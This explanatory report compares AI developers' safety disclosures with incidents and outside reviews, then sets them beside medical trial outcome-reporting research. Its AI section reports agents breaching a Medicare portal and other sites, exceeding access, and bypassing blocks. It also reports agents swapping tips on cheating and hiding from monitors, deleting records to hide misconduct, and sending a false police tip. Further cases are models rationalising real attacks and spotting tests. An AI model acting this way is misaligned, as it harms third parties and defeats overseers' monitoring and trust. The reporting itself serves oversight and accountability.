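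The researchers couldn't attribute these differences to a particular cause. If DeepSeek V3 answers differently at two endpoints, for instance, one host may have added a filter or a hidden instruction, compressed the model or installed another version. Differences between languages can occur without any change to the system, because the same model may behave less safely in one language than in another. In that case, the published evaluation could describe the right version and still not apply to many of its users. The probes are examples and can't be used to estimate how common such differences are.

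Companies document some of the possible causes. DeepSeek kept the label "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases, according to *Silent Updates*. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. None of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API reveals which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Better records are possible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents.

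*Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update. This doesn't mean that most updates make models less safe, but readers need to know whether a model has been updated since it was tested.

### Scoring a developer's forecast after release

Most test scores in system cards are not predictions of how often something will go wrong in use, so later events can't prove them wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe an attempt by OpenAI to predict these rates. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of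 a tool. After the release, the team used the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series.

For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the post-release measurements, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The headline result covers 13 cases where the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that previously made models misbehave, got 7 right. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest come from earlier releases that the team analysed in hindsight.

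Results were more mixed for the hypotheses that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance. They expected the simulation to be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Overall it was not, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributes this mostly to differences between its simulation and the real product.

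These failures make the study more credible, because a company that reported selectively would probably have left them out. But OpenAI did the scoring, and only OpenAI has the real conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time. An outside researcher could therefore make a rough forecast, but would need OpenAI to publish the real rates to score it.

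The study also found that models can easily recognise conventional tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will be too favourable.

The evidence for agents is more limited. The scored forecasts leave out API and enterprise customers and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They also cover only the next reply, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model use live tools could cause the harm the team is trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex.

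At first, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The team also published forecasts of how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI. But a simulation that looks realistic to another model could still give the wrong rates of behavior, and the team has scored only its chat forecasts against real use.

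## Incidents and outside reviews compared with what developers had said

OpenAI's forecasts could be scored only with OpenAI's own data. But what a developer said can sometimes be compared with what happened, either because an agent left traces on someone else's computers or because the developer searched its old logs and found something its earlier documents had left out.

A developer's disclosures can conflict with incidents or outside reviews for several reasons. A statement may have been false when the developer made it, or the developer may have known about an event and waited to report it. The developer may also not have known about the problem, in which case an honest employee would have written the same document. Better monitoring would help in that case, but penalties for lying would not.

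### Perplexity's published crawler identities

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, publishes the names and internet addresses its software uses to visit websites. PerplexityBot collects pages for search results, and Perplexity-User fetches pages to answer a user's question. Website owners can use this information to block either one. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for millions of websites, reported that Perplexity was also using crawlers it had not declared.

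Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they blocked both of its declared crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all automated visitors to stay away, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers contained details from the pages. When a site blocked the declared crawlers, Cloudflare saw requests from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare estimated 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers.

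Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, which rents out automated browsers to many customers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not crawling, so the rules for crawlers should not apply.

If Perplexity's numbers are right, Cloudflare overstated the undeclared traffic by a factor of at least 60. But Perplexity's reply implies that some of its requests arrived through another company's browsers, and a website owner relying on the published names would not have recognised them. The results from the test sites are hard to dismiss as a mix-up, because Cloudflare created the sites and asked the questions itself. Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for blocking crawlers.

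This is probably the clearest example of a false statement by an agent developer, if Perplexity meant its list to be complete. A website owner who used the list to block Perplexity would surely have assumed it was. Perplexity explained its use of BrowserBase only after Cloudflare published its findings.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia,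 the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10.

The agency therefore heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI may have failed to detect it for up to 54 of those days, but for at least the last 29 it knew and failed to tell the agency.

OpenAI's public statements in those four weeks gave little hint of this. In July its agents had also hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and OpenAI disclosed that attack the day after discovering it. In a September 5 statement, which Engadget reprinted in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected "in less significant ways". That may have been true, but readers could not tell that a government health portal was among those not yet notified.

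Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after it arrived. The government told the public on September 23.

The email is fairly consistent with the government's later description of the incident. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and the government later described access to non-public information and an ability to write files. OpenAI also said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but it based this on its own review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia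 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government now plans to require rapid notification. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

### What OpenAI withheld and what it had not found

OpenAI disclosed another incident only after outsiders exposed it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had been trading tips on cheating and on hiding their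 behaviour from human monitors.

The activity went back to mid-May, and the researchers published their findings on September 4. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki's records show that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that someone at the company had noticed.

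OpenAI answered that it had already described similar cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers had not authorised or wanted, in publications that included its report on GPT-5.6. This defence has some merit, since Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference about agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But readers can't learn from a general description of a behaviour that agents have filled a stranger's website with thousands of posts. OpenAI also said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such events, although it had already signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

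On September 16 OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. It came with six reports covering the previous six months. By October 16 the series had grown to 19 incidents, the earliest from January and the latest from October 6. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June. The four newest incidents in the series all happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

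One of those entries shows that a company can have a record of an event without anyone there knowing about it. An agent bypassed a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI used another AI model to grade the agent's work, but that model did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. OpenAI did not name the website, so outsiders can't easily compare its account with the site's own logs.

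*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes an investigation by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce reported further attacks on the University of New Mexico's digital library and on Data USA, a free site for US government data. It found strong evidence of similar activity as far back as March and weaker evidence from November 2025, both earlier than anything OpenAI had acknowledged at the time. Some activity continued until at least September 16, about a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls.

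A second investigation, by the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, counted 55 websites from which OpenAI agents had taken data between March and September 20. Most of the data was public, according to Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026), so the count does not mean there were 55 successful break-ins.

Nolan asks whether OpenAI had withheld these events or had not known about them. Website records can show when an agent visited, but not when someone at OpenAI found out. In the Medicare case, the tabled documents give a date by which the company knew. Without such a date, outsiders can establish that an earlier account was incomplete, but not that the company was hiding anything.

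### Claude's actions on real systems during tests

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to examine about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. On July 30, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

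Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target in an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it identified them as real.

In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which changed the July account. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search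 found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic also withdrew its explanation of why the incidents happened. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on repeated statements in Claude's written reasoning. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing.

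So the July explanation was probably false when Anthropic published it. It looks like an honest mistake, because Anthropic itself ran the experiments that undermined the explanation and published them about six weeks later. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. The first analysis was limited because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, which is a drawback of short deadlines.

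The incidents also expose a weakness in earlier system cards. Anthropic had described milder versions of the same behaviour, such as Claude Fable 5 rationalising price-fixing in a business simulation, but nothing in its pre-release audits indicated behaviour this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic built one afterwards, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Buyers would have had a quite different picture of Mythos 5 if its system card had included that result.

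Anthropic may even have had the relevant records when it wrote some of the cards. The incidents took place in the kind of tests it regularly runs before release, and one involved an early version of a model. But Anthropic could have had the transcripts without knowing what was in them, especially since there were hundreds of millions.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a further case on August 4, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

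On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes less harmful actions its models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the actions minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". These cases do not contradict Anthropic's September statement, which ruled out only incidents of similar or worse severity. However, a reader who missed that qualification could easily have thought the list was complete.

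### What reviewers with inside access could add

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on site for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents had done and why. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no additional information important to their conclusions. This is more useful than an unexplained redaction because readers have an outsider's word that the missing parts would not change the findings.

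However, virtually all the data the researchers reviewed came from July 7 to 13, while OpenAI had said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards from May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. The researchers state this limit clearly, but a buyer who read only that outsiders had investigated OpenAI could wrongly assume that they had looked at the whole period.

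A later METR review, published in October 2026 and based on deep access, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring. OpenAI has since widened that coverage. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents. METR may look at transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. These terms address some of the limits of a six-day visit, though METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

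### Candour and incomplete documents

Self-reported incidents are evidence of candour. Services Australia does not appear to have noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI wrote to it, and outsiders might never have discovered Anthropic's January incident. Both companies published embarrassing details, including model reasoning that made their agents look worse, and they could have searched fewer logs if they had wanted only to protect their reputations.

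Some of this openness came under pressure. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI promised a reporting framework the day after researchers published the wiki findings. The companies also decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Outsiders cannot see the rest, although a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry may obtain some records of them.

The same reports are evidence that earlier documents were incomplete. The table gives the dates for five incidents, all in 2026.

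| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | July | July 20 | July 21 |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, to the agency |
| OpenAI model spends from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August | September |
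| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July | About two months later | October 9, publicly |

The two companies could not disclose an event before they discovered it, so anything they published in the meantime left it out, however careful they were. The Opus 4.6 incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

Better monitoring should shorten these periods, and OpenAI says that it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. But Anthropic found that its new reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that some models had tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that early signals could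 have led to a faster response. A developer may therefore sincerely state that it has found no other incidents and still be wrong, because its logs were incomplete or its search missed something.

### Why these cases give no rate of inaccuracy

Calculating how often developers' statements are wrong would require counting all the statements that were checked, including those that proved true. But checks that confirm a statement may go unpublished. Cloudflare, for example, had no reason to publish an investigation of a crawler that used its declared name and stayed away from blocked pages.

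The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One searches all its logs, finds 19 and publishes them. The other checks a small sample, finds one and publishes that. The second company appears safer and its documents appear more accurate, although it has missed 19 incidents instead of one. For the same reason, OpenAI's 19 published incidents are not grounds for ranking it below a developer that has published none.

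Transluce or the Nightingale Collective can find break-ins and forum posts because these leave traces on other people's servers. But if a developer misstates how many internal tests it ran, or how many prompt injections succeeded, there may be no evidence outside the company. The known cases are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the numbers in most system cards.

Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give the frequency of serious incidents that one search found in a mixed collection of tests, training runs and other logs, not the share of Anthropic's statements that were wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception, but it scores the agents' conduct, not the truth of what developers published about them. To calculate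 an error rate, researchers would have to choose a set of statements before knowing which were true, then check every one against an independent record.

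## Medical trial reports compared with registries and regulators' files

Medical researchers have checked published claims against independent records for more than twenty years. The number of disagreements they find depends heavily on which records they use and what they count as a disagreement.

### How to compare a paper with its plan

Before a trial begins, the investigators write a protocol, a detailed plan that includes the outcomes they will measure. The primary outcome is the main test of the treatment, and secondary outcomes cover its other effects. A trial of a blood pressure drug might have blood pressure at 12 weeks as its primary outcome, with strokes, kidney function and dizziness as secondary ones.

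Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, describe how to check a paper's outcomes against the trial's original plan. The checker first looks for a protocol dated before the trial started, or a later one with a change log that shows the original outcomes. If no such protocol is public, the checker finds the last archived version of the trial's registry entry from before the start date. The checker lists every outcome in that version, then reads the whole paper and its appendices and notes whether the authors reported each outcome, left it out, or moved it between primary and secondary. Finally, the checker looks for outcomes in the paper that were not in the plan and that the authors did not identify as additions.

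Suppose the investigators in the blood pressure trial report blood pressure at 8 weeks instead of 12, leave out kidney function and add headaches, all without declaring the changes. The checker would count two omissions (blood pressure at 12 weeks and kidney function) and two undeclared additions (blood pressure at 8 weeks and headaches). Each time point counts as a separate outcome because investigators could otherwise measure blood pressure six times and publish only the best result.

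A change counts as correct reporting if the paper discloses it, as the CONSORT guideline requires, so the method measures only undisclosed changes. The method is also slow. In the COMPare project, a second researcher checked each trial, a senior academic repeated the extraction, and the assessment took one to seven hours per trial.

### Omissions that investigators denied

For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) had better records than most later researchers. The ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark gave them access to trial protocols from 1994 and 1995. The protocols covered 274 randomised trials, of which 102 had led to journal articles. Those 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes in total.

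Eighty-two of the trials had a defined primary outcome, in the protocol or in the paper. In 51 of them (62%), the investigators had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. None of their papers mentioned an amendment to the protocol.

Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether there were any outcomes they had planned to compare but had not reported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said there were none. All 42 were wrong, because their protocols or the methods sections of their own papers included outcomes for which they had published no results.

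The 42 investigators did not necessarily lie. The protocols were about eight years old by the time of the study, and a doctor may forget a minor measurement or not think of it as an outcome. Still, the answers to this simple question were useless as a check on the papers. Surveys of AI companies, such as the one used in the AI Safety Index, could have the same problem, because a sincere employee may not remember every test that colleagues planned and dropped.

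Trial reports were also more likely to give full data for statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely to arise by chance if the treatment had no effect. For outcomes that measured benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high when the result was significant, which is equivalent to full reporting of 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high, but this is a rough estimate from only 18 trials.

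### How often registered and published outcomes differ

Most researchers cannot see an ethics committee's files, so they use public registries. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that compared trials' registered outcomes with their published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the registered and the published primary outcome. The results ranged from none of 66 trials in one study to 23 of 25 in another.

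The choice of registry version explains part of this variation. The median was 26% in the eighteen studies that used the entry as it stood when the researchers looked it up, and 41% in the six that used the version from before the trial enrolled patients. The difference is probably because some investigators edit the entry to match the paper, which hides the discrepancy from anyone who checks only the latest version. Jones and colleagues consider 41% the more informative figure.

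Commercial funding does not explain the problem. Nine of the studies compared discrepancies in industry-funded trials with those in other trials. Eight found no significant difference, and one found fewer in the industry-funded trials. Academics also benefit from a striking result, and they may have fewer staff to keep records. This is a reason not to assume that a university lab or a nonprofit reports its AI tests more faithfully than a company does.

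Later studies found similar rates. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found that 130 of 389 trials (33%) had changed a primary outcome that was clearly registered in advance. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) covers 466 papers. In 27%, the primary outcomes did not match the registry at all, and in another 21% they matched only partly. Only four papers included specific reasons for the differences.

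### Five leading journals and their replies

Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015, and wrote a letter to the journal about each misreported trial. All five journals were on CONSORT's public list of endorsers.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
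|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 23 of 58 (40%) |

Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter. The share is high partly because a single omission was enough to require one, and the average trial had 12 secondary outcomes. Thirteen trials (19%) had at least one primary outcome that the authors did not report anywhere. Authors also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

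*The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to submit a letter, but it took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial report, and no other journal corrected the outcomes in any of the 58 reports.

Some editors rejected the standard itself. In emails that Goldacre and colleagues put online, Dan Longo, a deputy editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Goldacre and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure how common outcome switching was, not compliance with CONSORT, and had used the guideline because its reporting methods were important and widely accepted.

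Longo also argued that the journal had no space for every outcome. That is hard to reconcile with all the outcomes that authors added, and Goldacre and colleagues had counted an outcome as reported even if it appeared only in an online appendix. Longo also said that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol themselves, but few readers will spend several hours checking one paper, and many probably assume that the journal has already done so.

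The editors of *Annals* objected that a trial's original outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Goldacre and colleagues accept changes if the paper discloses them, and they used the registry only when they could not find a pre-trial protocol. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol. One paper said the protocol would be supplied on request, but when Goldacre and colleagues asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected that statement in the paper. The journal later began requiring a protocol to be published with every trial, a change it said it had already planned.

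The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues answered all six. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The COMPare team acknowledges two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. It had published all its coding sheets, so authors and editors with a motive to find errors could look for them.

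A companion paper by Goldacre and colleagues (2019) covers replies from 20 research teams. Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Some teams wrote that they would publish the missing results later. One of these said it had already explained this in its paper, but Goldacre and colleagues could find no such explanation. Others argued that readers should trust the investigators because they had not meant to manipulate the findings. Another team objected to counting one measure again for each follow-up visit.

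The objection about follow-up visits is a reasonable criticism of the totals, since one trial with many visits can add a lot of discrepancies. The editors are probably also right that many omissions would not change a doctor's view of a treatment. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge this, so their 87% is the share of trials with undisclosed departures from the plan, whether or not their conclusions were misleading.

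### Results that differ between the registry and the paper

Registries can also contain results, which US law requires for many trials. Researchers can then compare the results in the registry with those in the published report, instead of comparing the trial's registered plan with the report.

Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries with journal articles for 94 phase III trials, the large late-stage tests that usually come before a drug's approval. The articles had all appeared in high-impact journals in 2016 or the first half of 2017. In 74% of the trials, Talebi and colleagues found at least one discrepancy in the patients' characteristics, the treatment, the main result or the serious side effects.

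The 74% overstates the conflict between the two sources, because it includes items that Talebi and colleagues could not compare. For example, if the registry gives patients' ages in bands and the paper gives only the average, both may be right. Many of the real differences were small. The sources disagreed on the primary outcome in 20 trials (21%), but only one of these involved a different outcome, and the other 19 had different results for the same one. The reporting of serious side effects is more worrying, because the two accounts matched in only 41 of the 93 trials that had both, conflicted in 24 and could not be compared in 28.

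The investigators or their sponsor usually supply both accounts, so the same error can appear in both and a match is weaker evidence than it seems. When the accounts differ, an outsider knows that something needs explaining but not which version is right.

Vuković and Pranić (2025), in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that these problems persist. They compared the registry entries and papers of 258 trials of drugs used in anaesthesia. Primary outcomes were consistent in 77.5% of trials and secondary outcomes in 27.9%. Every trial had a discrepancy in at least one category they examined. Because they used the latest version of each registry entry, they would have missed outcomes that investigators had changed in both the entry and the paper.

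They also found discrepancies in serious side effects in 62.4% of the trials. Most often, the authors hadn't mentioned in the paper that no serious side effects occurred. That may be harmless in a single trial, but when a paper doesn't mention side effects, readers can't tell whether there were none or the authors left them out. Readers of system cards have the same problem when a developer doesn't mention a test.

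### How 51% became 94% for antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much better records than a public registry. A company that wants approval for a drug must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application, and must specify its methods of analysis in advance. It later submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The agency therefore knows about trials that are never published in a journal.

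For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants, some through colleagues who had made freedom of information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team then searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the drug companies about any they couldn't find. Few articles identified a primary outcome, so the team used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results.

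| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Of the 51 trials that were published, it considered 37 positive, or 73%. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials would therefore have raised the apparent success rate by about 21 percentage points, even if every published paper had been accurate.

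Eleven other papers presented an unsuccessful or questionable trial as a success. Adding these to the 37 gives 48 positive papers out of 51, or 94%. Nine of the 11 left out the disappointing primary result, and two gave more prominence to a better one.

Leaving trials unpublished and rewriting failures as successes reinforce each other. If all 74 trials had appeared in journals and authors had rewritten the same 11, readers would have seen 49 successes out of 74, or 66%, which is 15 points above the true rate of 51%. Rewriting actually added 22 points because so few honest reports of failure remained to offset it.

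The table also shows roughly how accurate companies and investigators were in what they chose to publish. Of the 48 papers with a positive result, 11 (23%) described trials that the FDA had not judged positive. Only three of the 51 papers reported an unsuccessful trial.

In the FDA's data, the drugs still worked better than placebo, but by less than in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit in standard deviations, which allows comparisons between trials that use different depression scales. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher.

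Some of these numbers depend on judgement. The FDA's verdict was unclear for 12 of the 36 trials that were not positive, and Turner and colleagues had to decide whether each paper gave a positive impression. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so some of the "unpublished" results had probably appeared in that form. They could not tell whether companies had withheld the other results or journals had rejected them.

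Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as unsuccessful, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint paper that handled patients who dropped out differently and reported a significant benefit.

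Reporting was clearly better for the newer drugs. By the 2022 count, investigators had accurately published 47% of the unsuccessful trials of these drugs, compared with 11% for the older ones. The exaggeration of the benefit also fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. All eight badly reported trials of the newer drugs were of the same two drugs, and the two newest had none. However, four drugs are a small sample.

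### Telling harmless discrepancies from biased ones

A discrepancy is biased if it depends on how the results turned out, but many discrepancies have other causes. Investigators may drop an outcome because a machine broke or because new research showed that the measure was unreliable. They may submit a paper before the last data arrive and then update the registry. In one trial in the COMPare sample, the authors reported hospital stays separately for patients who survived and patients who died. Otherwise, a treatment that killed people quickly could have appeared to shorten the average stay. The change was sensible, but the authors explained it only after Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal.

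Discrepancies that mostly favour one kind of result suggest bias. Among the 51 Danish trials with altered primary outcomes, the changes favoured significant results in 16 and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed in 11 and unclear in 10. This is little evidence that investigators chose primary outcomes for their significance. Jones and colleagues report that in the median study, half of the changes they could assess favoured significant results. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often changes made for legitimate reasons would also favour significant results.

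The antidepressant papers are much stronger evidence of bias. All 11 papers that conflicted with the FDA's verdict made the trial look better. Careless reporting would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

Some investigators also admit to biased omissions. Chan and colleagues received explanations for missing measures of benefit in 23 trials. The reasons included results that were not significant (seven trials), a lack of space (seven) and a lack of clinical importance (seven). Chan and Altman (2005), in *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, found the same three reasons among the most common in a later survey. A lack of space may be a real constraint, but authors still choose what to cut, and they usually know the results when they do.

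The 31%, 41% and 87% figures are therefore better evidence of how often readers get a different set of results from the one investigators planned, without being told. They can't be used as rates of dishonesty.

### What a registry cannot reveal

A registry is of little use if investigators enter their plans too late or too vaguely. Chen and colleagues looked up 559 trial papers and found that 4 trials were unregistered, 92 were registered only after they finished, and 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry. Nobody could therefore use the registry to check whether the primary outcome had been switched in these 170 papers (30%). Late registration was also common among the anaesthesia trials (28.7%).

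A vague registry entry lets investigators choose the details afterwards. If they register only "depression" as the outcome, they can later pick whichever scale and date gave the best result, and the paper will still match the entry. Having several records for one trial can cause a similar problem. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol.

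Even from a precise and early registry entry, readers can learn only that an outcome is missing from the paper. They can't tell whether the result was unfavourable unless the investigators also post it. Turner and colleagues could identify the 11 rewritten trials because the FDA had the results as well as the plans.

A registry also can't show what investigators already knew when they registered. In medicine, it is hard to run a full trial secretly before registering, because a trial takes months or years and involves patients, hospitals and an ethics committee. An AI developer could test an agent overnight, look at the scores and register the test the next morning as if it had not yet been run.

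## Checklists and signed statements compared with what was done

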